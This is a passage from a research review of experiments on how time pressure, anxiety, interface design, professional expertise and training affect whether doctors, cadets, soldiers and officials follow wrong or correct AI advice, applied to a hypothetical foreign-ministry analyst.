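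By contrast, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found no evidence that time pressure made people rely more on an aid. In the study, 45 novices searched X-ray images for guns and knives, with 5 or 10 seconds per bag. Accuracy fell from 90.4 to 83.7 percent under the shorter limit, and the drop was about the same with and without the aid. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier experiments had used harsher time limits. Their aid was also right only 85 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for people working alone, so relying on it more would have been a mistake. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

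In these results, time pressure doesn't consistently make people rely more on advice. This may be because hurried people keep whatever answer they already have. Swaroop and colleagues describe research on anchoring in which people under time pressure stop adjusting from their starting point sooner. People who see the advice first would therefore tend to keep it. Those who have already answered would keep their own answer, which is what Cao and colleagues found. This explanation is incomplete, because in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments the people who answered first also copied slightly more bad advice under pressure, though that increase was uncertain.

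If this explanation is roughly right, the order in which the desk officer works matters as much as her deadline. She had settled on 20 percent before she opened the model, so haste should have favoured her own number. But she read the model's draft of the memo before writing anything herself, so haste should have favoured the draft.

She had half an hour for the memo, far longer than the time limits in these experiments, which ranged from 2 seconds to about a minute. But the aids in the experiments gave short answers, while a language model makes many claims. Half an hour may be as tight a limit for checking those claims as 12 seconds is for checking a choice of vehicle.

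Time pressure can also change how people feel about a decision without visibly changing the decision. Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with 4 or 15 seconds for each decision. They reported that neither the time limit nor AI advice affected how often participants attacked. But participants felt less responsible with AI advice than without it (69 compared with 75, on a scale from −100 to 100) and slightly less responsible when hurried (71 compared with 73). The paper doesn't report how often participants followed wrong advice, so we can't tell from it whether feeling less responsible made them less careful.

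### Anxiety

Officials in a crisis may be frightened as well as hurried. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reported eight experiments and found that anxious people were more likely than people in a neutral mood to seek advice and rely on it. Psych Your Mind's summary of the paper, *jumpy and jonesing for guidance* (2012), adds that they were also worse at telling good advice from bad and at discounting advice from someone with a conflict of interest. The proposed reason is that anxiety lowers people's confidence in their own judgement.

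If this is right, anxiety is worse than haste alone, because it would make people seek more advice while making them less able to tell good advice from bad. However, Gino co-authored several other papers that journals have since retracted over concerns about their data, so the finding needs independent confirmation before anyone bases policy on it. The finding is also about anxiety in general, and a deadline may not make people anxious in the same way.

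Gino and colleagues did not find this effect for every negative emotion, and *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* cites research in which anger made people take less advice and gratitude made them take more. A minister who is angry with a neighbouring government may therefore resist advice that a frightened minister would accept. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) suggests that stress can also use up attention, so that people decide by intuition whether to rely on an automated system. That could increase or reduce reliance, depending on their intuition about the system.

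### Judging before seeing the advice

If advice has the most influence on people who have no view yet, an obvious remedy is to make them form one first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", which are features that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes three of them: asking people to decide before they see the recommendation, making them wait, and showing the recommendation only if they ask for it. Together these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's recommendation did. They helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency that chooses its software by staff satisfaction may well reject the most effective designs.

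In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people under time pressure who had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation copied 44 percent of the bad recommendations instead of 59 percent, but took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. In 20 minutes, they would complete about 22 puzzles instead of 29. At the accuracy in the table, they would earn about 17 points instead of 22 and copy about four bad recommendations instead of seven. The extra output from skipping the first answer is probably worth more for routine forms, but avoiding one copied mistake could easily justify the delay when deciding whether to evacuate an embassy. Without timers, answering first took only three seconds longer, but its effect on copying was too small to distinguish from chance.

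Some people may not need the delay. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who copied a lot of bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to keep doing so. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people were 70 percent accurate when they had to answer before seeing the advice, and 55 percent accurate when they saw it immediately. The others were about as accurate either way, and faster with immediate advice. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a ministry could watch how its staff use a tool on test cases and delay the advice only for those who often copy bad advice.

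Answering before seeing advice can also make people ignore good advice. Experts who have already put effort into a diagnosis may pay less attention to the AI's, a risk Swaroop and colleagues cite from Fogliato and colleagues' *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment on reading X-rays. The same experiment found no difference in the time taken, so the extra time needed to answer first evidently varies with the task.

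Showing advice only on request did less well in a recent test. Kokje and colleagues had 80 people judge 160 pairs of faces with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. The AI's answer appeared automatically for half the pairs. For the rest, participants had to ask for it, which they did about 27 percent of the time. Having to ask did not clearly change their overall accuracy. They missed some correct answers that would have helped them, and their gain on pairs where the AI was wrong could have been due to chance. They also agreed with the AI more when they had asked for its answer, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure.

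Most weights of advice come from experiments that already include this safeguard, because the formula needs a first estimate. They may therefore understate an adviser's influence on officials who consult a model before thinking about the question. The desk officer could write down her own estimate first in about a minute, but she would have to do so for each new question, since practising alone did not protect people in the tissue task. This also would not stop her from gradually learning the model's bias, as people did with the sad and happy faces even though they always answered first.

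## Does professional expertise protect against wrong AI advice?

Most people in the experiments on advice were new to their tasks, such as prescribing medicine to aliens. But the desk officer in the foreign ministry has watched the same units train every autumn, so she can compare a model's claims with what she knows. Experience may also give her the confidence to keep her own answer when the model's differs. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Those with more experience relied on the AI less, as did those more confident in their unaided estimates.

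But expertise could also make an officer easier to mislead. Someone who has used a tool for months without trouble may stop checking it, and routine work may have a similar effect. The pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Experts are also good at defending conclusions, including ones they got from a machine. If the model puts the chance of an attack at 60 percent, the officer can probably think of more reasons for that figure than a novice could.

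Resisting wrong advice helps little if the expert resists correct advice just as much. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experts tended to discount even superior recommendations, while novices followed poor ones. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

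The richest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can give working doctors wrong advice about cases with known answers.

### Years of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each to a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

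| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes a study of three groups of radiologists with different levels of experience. The groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right. On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, got five or six right, while the inexperienced radiologists got two or three.

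The drop from 82 to 46 percent probably overstates how much wrong suggestions hurt the veterans' accuracy. All the radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, and the correct ones presumably raised the 82 percent above what the veterans would have achieved alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that real systems make far fewer errors than the one in the study and that no patient depended on these readings. The estimate also comes from only five veterans.

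Two other experiments found stronger protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called 63 percent of these scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 percent with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60 to 47 percent, while very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

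The other experiment, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested primary care doctors and medical students on ear infections. It used a ratio that is above 1 when the AI misleads people toward wrong diagnoses. The ratio was 1.4 for students and fell steadily with experience, to 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years in practice. These doctors were also less likely than students to keep their own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. At least in this task, experienced doctors seem to have judged the advice better rather than simply ignoring it.

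Experience may have helped more with the brain scans because the AI marked a particular spot, which an experienced reader could inspect and dismiss. A BI-RADS category sums up a whole breast image, so a radiologist who doubts it has to judge the image again.

Experts also seem less prone to automation bias when the task comes from their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four others. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and where other studies did the same and found bias, the evidence was much weaker. However, many of the remaining studies used online workers, who are paid to finish quickly and have little stake in the answer, so the experts may have done better because they cared more rather than because of their knowledge.

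### Training in AI, explanations and sources

Employers can teach officials how language models fail, which is quicker than waiting for them to gain 15 years of experience. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

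Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those offered recommendations with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 20). That difference is averaged over all six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If the errors didn't affect scores in the other three, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases that contained them. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

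The course evidently didn't fully protect the physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but we can't tell because, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The model's age matters little here, since the researchers wrote the errors into its advice.

Another proposed safeguard is to show experts why the system reached its answer. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were 73.0 percent accurate. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, an AI would lower accuracy overall if its predictions were biased in more than about a fifth of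 cases.

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, which should have revealed the bias. Clinicians who saw them still lost 9.1 points of diagnostic accuracy. That was about two points less than clinicians who saw no heatmap, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians' median age was 34, so the result is weaker evidence about people late in their careers.

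Explanations in words have worked better, but their effect depends on the format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 difficult cases to 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised accuracy by 5 points, which could be due to chance.

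When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same diagnosis 30 percent of the time. Those who saw the wrong diagnosis at the top of a list of five possibilities, each with a short justification, gave it 63 to 80 percent of the time. GPT-4's errors differed between formats, so differences between the cases may explain part of this gap. But doctors are trained to write such lists, and they may find a wrong answer more convincing in that format. Officials could likewise find wrong advice more convincing when a model writes it in their ministry's house style.

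Analysts might trust sources more than explanations, because checking sources is a large part of their job. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

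In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the passages seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the quality of the passages, and physicians who already doubted themselves may have rated the passages more generously. Still, no passage could have shown that a wrong answer was right, so the physicians seem to have mistaken passages about the right disease or drug for evidence for the model's answer. An intelligence tool that cites real cables could mislead an analyst in the same way if the cables concern the right army but don't show what it intends to do.

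### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

An expert who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may not have got it from the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but displayed its suggestions in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56 percent of the time if they saw the suggestion and 39 percent if they did not. Only the difference of about 17 points might reflect the effect of seeing the suggestion, and it could also be due to chance.

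The assistant also helped overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis in a list of up to three in 75 percent of consultations with it and 62 percent without it. The cases were deliberately hard, the doctors working alone could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

Rates of automation bias also depend heavily on what researchers count. Rosbach and colleagues report that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about 7 percent of the time, within the 6 to 11 percent that an earlier review found across medical fields. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong, which is 35 percent of those cases but only 2 percent of all 736 decisions. A hospital can use the 2 percent figure to estimate total harm at the model's current error rate. The 35 percent figure is a better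 guide to what would happen if the model failed more often.

Experts can also make errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the AI failed to flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service. On scans where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they used the AI.

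Doctors also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have ignored its correct suggestions or asked it the wrong questions, but the trial did not test which. Doctors don't discount AI advice in every setting, though. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave an AI's advice an average weight of about 0.54. Bailey and colleagues found a lower weight, 0.39, across experiments on advice.

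In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

### How much evidence is enough

Accuracy alone can hide a change in the kind of mistakes people make. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, therefore measures two things separately. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart. The decision threshold, or criterion (c), is how much evidence she requires before she says yes:

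d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of real cases she says yes to. F is the false alarm rate, the share of other cases she says yes to. Z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 69 percent becomes about 0.5, 93 percent becomes about 1.5, and rates below 50 percent become negative. A higher c means a stricter threshold.

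Suppose the desk officer judges 200 past troop build-ups, of which 100 ended in an attack and 100 were exercises. Working alone, she identifies 69 of the attacks and mistakes 7 of the exercises for attacks. Her d′ is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, and her c is −0.5 × (0.5 − 1.5) = 0.5. With a model's recommendations, she identifies 93 of the attacks but mistakes 31 of the exercises for attacks. Her d′ is still 2, but her c has fallen to −0.5.

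She makes 38 mistakes either way, so her accuracy stays at 81 percent. But she now misses 7 attacks instead of 31, and raises 31 false alarms instead of 7. A government may well prefer this, since a missed attack can do more harm than a needless evacuation. Still, the ministry should choose the threshold for raising an alarm deliberately, and it won't notice the change if it tracks only accuracy.

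In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for such a shift in 290 people in the UK. In each puzzle, participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. They did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. Some worked alone, and others got yes-or-no recommendations that were right 70 percent of the time, with or without further help. A final group could explore the evidence with AI but got no recommendation.

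Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who got recommendations required less evidence to accept a theme than people working alone. Their threshold was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower when the AI also explained its recommendation and showed its uncertainty. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those working alone, but they took 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for those given a bare recommendation.

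The lower threshold may have made people slightly more accurate. The baseline in Benk and Miller's model was a strict 1.16, so people rejected many themes that were really there. If their d′ was 1, for example, a drop of 0.34 would have raised the share of real themes they found from 25% to 37%, and the share of absent themes they wrongly accepted from 5% to 9%.

Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, but their evidence for this is weak. Their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the task, not professionals. They were better than novices at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different on average. That doesn't show that recommendations shifted both groups equally. If the experts' threshold stayed at 1.0 while the novices' fell from 1.1 to 0.9, both groups would average 1.0 even though only the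 novices had changed. A proper test would compare the size of the shift between the groups, and Benk and Miller don't report one.

### Better-informed listeners

The medical experiments concern recommendations, and there is much less evidence on whether knowledge protects people from political arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues provide the only direct clue. They measured how much listeners knew about each issue before talking with an AI or a human persuader. The AI was more persuasive than humans by 7.0 points among less informed listeners and 5.4 points among better informed ones. Of the 14 listener characteristics tested, only issue knowledge and initial attitude clearly changed the size of the AI's advantage.

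These figures measure how much more the AI persuaded people than humans did, not the AI's total effect. Suppose the AI shifted both groups by 13 points, while human persuaders shifted the less informed by 6.0 and the better informed by 7.6. The AI's lead would be 7.0 points among the less informed and 5.4 among the better informed, but knowledge would have given no protection against the AI. Alternatively, knowledge may have made both the AI and humans less persuasive, in which case it protects people more than the change in the lead suggests.

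The better informed were still members of the public, and may have differed from the others in education or in how firmly they held their views. Even if knowledge explained the whole 1.6-point difference, most of the AI's lead would remain.

### From the clinic to the ministry

The medical evidence shows that even careful, knowledgeable people can follow wrong AI advice. It also gives some reason to expect a veteran official to follow such advice less often than a new one, at least in work she knows well.

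How well a desk officer's expertise protects her from wrong AI advice probably depends on how easily she can check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on a scan, but the desk officer can't directly observe a foreign government's intentions. Checking a conclusion about them takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently, as Sánchez notes of open-ended diagnosis, and she may be using the model because she lacks the time for that.

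Slow feedback makes experience less reliable. A radiologist can learn from a biopsy within days or weeks that she misread a mammogram. If the desk officer predicts an attack that never comes, she may not know months later whether she was wrong or the neighbour changed its plans. Twenty years of such work could make her more confident without making her much more accurate. She would then reject more of the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

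Experts may also lose skill if they come to depend on AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. When working without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study had no comparison group and covered only the three months before and after the change, so something else may have caused the drop.

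Some policy advice can't be scored as right or wrong. Two experienced officials can agree that the chance of an attack is 20 percent and still disagree about whether to evacuate embassy families, because they weigh the risks differently. Researchers can test whether officials catch a false fact or a bad forecast, but they have no answer key for determining which official was misled about the evacuation. A desk officer's experience should help most if the model misstates where military units trained last year, and may help much less if the model estimates a 60 percent chance of an attack when the evidence supports 30.

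## What do experiments with soldiers, analysts and security professionals show?

Researchers have tested far fewer soldiers and security professionals than doctors. Most of those tested were slow to follow an AI's advice, sometimes even when they should have. But the most detailed experiment tested cadets identifying aircraft, and nobody seems to have published an experiment in which diplomats or intelligence analysts argue with a language model.

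### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft in pictures. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. This task suits an experiment because, unlike most security questions, it has a right answer. Participants practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

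After most of these pictures, an adviser gave its own identification, and participants could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst and whether it was right. They also varied whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

Each participant also received a score for AI background, which combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 percent for those with middle scores and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

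The curve shows who relied on the AI most, but not who relied on it too much, because it counts every change of answer, whether the change corrected a mistake or introduced one. The share of changes that corrected a mistake is more direct evidence about over-reliance. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so there is also little data at the top of the scale.

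A one-hour introduction to AI might therefore make some of a ministry's staff more inclined to follow AI advice. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew about AI, and who probably differed in other ways too, so their study didn't test the effect of teaching people about it.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to West Point cadets who were taking a compulsory course in international relations. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the test in return for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course grade. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

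| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, adviser well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier trials where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept first answer after correct AI advice, share of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

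Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). The headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent understate the error because they include trials in which the AI was right.

These rates probably understate the gap between cadets and the public. Wrong advice can only change an answer that was right to begin with, and cadets were right more often. If both groups did as well on these pictures as they had in practice, cadets abandoned about 11 percent (8.3/0.77) of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and the public abandoned about 35 percent (18.2/0.52).

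Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice doesn't make them more willing to accept correct advice. The figures don't support this conclusion. Each of the 236 cadets judged five easier pictures, and the AI gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so there should be about 524 trials with AI advice on these pictures. The researchers report 516, so their percentages must cover nearly all of these trials, including those in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

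The AI was right in about 258 of the 516 trials, and the researchers counted 229 of these as rejections. But cadets who got 77 percent right in practice can't have disagreed with the correct answer nearly nine times in ten. Most of these "rejections" must be cases in which a cadet gave the right answer, learned that the AI agreed and had no reason to change it.

That leaves about 29 trials in which cadets accepted a correction, out of perhaps 60 in which they needed one. The same calculation for the public gives about 78 out of 380. Cadets may therefore have accepted good corrections about half the time and the public about a fifth of the time, as one would expect if training protects officials. But the estimate is rough, and a dozen trials more or fewer would change the cadets' figure considerably.

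Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did. Neither group clearly distinguished between AI and human advisers. Relying more on a well-tested source is sensible if the claims about testing are true. In this experiment, those claims didn't help people judge the advice, because the researchers chose at random whether it was right, regardless of how they described the adviser. Because cadets take testing seriously, a supplier could mislead them by exaggerating how thoroughly it has tested a tool.

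Advice that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no better than guessing, so participants who could recognise the aircraft did best to ignore it. Officials will mostly use systems that are right far more often, and earlier research found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice.

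### Does training explain the difference?

All West Point cadets learn about military technology and the basics of AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training protected the cadets, though they say they can't prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), goes further than the experiment supports, because the researchers did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones.

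One rival explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. The public scored 52 percent in practice, about what people would get by guessing between two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's. In the nine-country sample, people who got every practice picture right changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

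After adjustment for practice score, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, cadets still had about 61 percent lower odds of following wrong advice. But the practice score is a crude measure of skill, because it is based on only five pictures and someone guessing has a 50 percent chance of getting at least three right. Adjusting for it therefore removes only part of the effect of skill.

The same analysis found little evidence that AI lessons explain the difference. Cadets scored much higher than the public on AI background (0.41 compared with 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). If knowing about AI protected people, those with higher scores should have followed wrong advice less often, but there was no sign that they did. Other possible explanations are military training in making decisions under pressure, West Point's selective admissions, and greater effort on the test.

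The samples also differ in ways the analysis did not adjust for. The public took the test in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft pictures had not changed and that most people still know little about AI. This is a reasonable reply about skill at the task, but people may have become more cautious about AI after three years of using chatbots that make things up. The cadets were also at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries.

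A better test would randomly choose half of a class to take the AI training first, then give everyone the aircraft task before the other half takes the training. It still wouldn't show how the results apply to senior officers, since the cadets were under 23 on average and had not yet commanded troops. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

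### Professionals who hold back

Experience can also make people reject good advice. In a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore, national security professionals gave an algorithm's forecasts less weight than members of the public did. They discounted advice from people too, and hardly revised their own forecasts. Their forecasts would have been more accurate if they had listened more.

This is the clearest evidence that resisting advice can do harm, because the forecasts could be scored and the algorithm's advice was useful. The professionals made forecasts as part of their work, so they had more reason than most people to trust their own. But their experience seems to have made them confident without helping them judge when to use advice.

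The same reluctance appeared in a much larger study of decisions to strike, *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) criticises legal scholars for assuming without evidence that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes.

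The researchers call this reluctance algorithm aversion, but whether it was a mistake depends on how reliable the AI was compared with the officers. It may be good judgment to want stronger grounds before following a machine's recommendation when civilians would die. A preference for human intelligence also doesn't show that soldiers would notice when the AI had picked the wrong target.

The effect of extra detail is therefore hard to judge without knowing whether the recommendations were right. Shandler and colleagues say that explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But in the hospital experiment with biased models, showing clinicians what the AI had relied on did little to stop them from following it. If extra detail makes people more likely to approve good and bad targets alike, they rely on the AI more but are no better at telling when it is wrong.

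Soldiers may also behave differently in a war. The paper, in a passage quoted under Schneier's post, mentions reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, approved many of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They say Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

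If so, the scepticism of individual soldiers may matter less than the rules they work under and the number of targets they have to review. Shereshevsky gives a hypothetical example in which human analysts find a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI finds fifty a day, about 180 times as many. Someone who examines a few cases carefully in an experiment may be less careful with the fiftieth target of the day.

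The Australian Army Research Centre describes realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, in which researchers recorded what participants did instead of asking what they would do. The findings suggest that some people may not consider an AI's data at all, although most researchers assume that people will give it at least some consideration.

### What officers say they would trust

Senior officers have more influence than cadets over which systems a military adopts, but researchers have mostly just asked these officers for their opinions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American military draws its generals and admirals from officers like them.

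Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which participants read imaginary cases with several features varied randomly at once, to show how much each feature matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology that the US Army might use in a major war. The descriptions varied the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, its effect on casualties and on the mission, who regulated it and which other country had adopted it, among other things. Officers then rated their trust, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

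Trust depended most on civilian deaths. It averaged 0.47 for systems that caused the most deaths, while most other averages were between about 0.6 and 0.7. Trust was 0.59 for moderately precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. It was higher for systems that shared control with a human (0.68) than for fully autonomous ones (0.59), and international regulation raised it by about 0.09. Trust showed no clear difference based on whether an ally or an adversary had adopted the technology.

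These officers, like the cadets, seem to trust a system more when they have evidence that it works. Their written comments also show a distrust that evidence might not remove. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", and added that AI would nonetheless be a big part of the future. An officer who acted on this view would sometimes reject advice from a system known to be more reliable, as the professional forecasters did.

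The survey can't show whether officers would act on these views, because no officer received any advice. The descriptions were also more about weapons and equipment than about a model that drafts options for a commander. Lushenko argues that these attitudes carry over from the battlefield to strategy, but suggests that other researchers test this with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war, for example.

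### Crises with AI in them

Christopher Whyte, a researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, has put security professionals through simulated crises, which bring them closer to a real decision. His best-known experiment varied the role of AI in an attack. Almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia had to respond to a foreign government interfering in an election, according to the VCU Wilder School. The attackers were human hackers in one version and hackers with AI assistance in another, while in a third an AI program directed the whole attack. The experiment did not test AI advice, although news coverage can make Whyte's experiments sound as if they did.

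Professionals who faced the AI-directed attack doubted their training, hesitated and asked for more intelligence. A small group who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession instead took risks and acted against their training. Experience and education moderated the response to hackers with AI assistance, but made no difference when an AI directed the attack.

These results concern fear of an AI opponent. Someone who hesitates when facing one may still accept whatever an AI on her own side recommends. Another of Whyte's papers, "Bolts from the blue", comes closer to that situation. It reports two simulations in which military and policy professionals had no AI, an AI that supported their decisions, or an AI with authority to decide for itself. According to the VCU Wilder School, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge,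 but behaved much as people do in crises without AI when it only supported their decisions.

That may be good news, because an aid that leaves behaviour unchanged has not obviously misled anyone. It could also mean that professionals relax when a system looks like an ordinary tool, even if its recommendations influence their decisions. Language models look this familiar to officials, who use them by typing questions into a window. Whyte's result would be more useful if the aid had given some participants sound recommendations and others bad ones.

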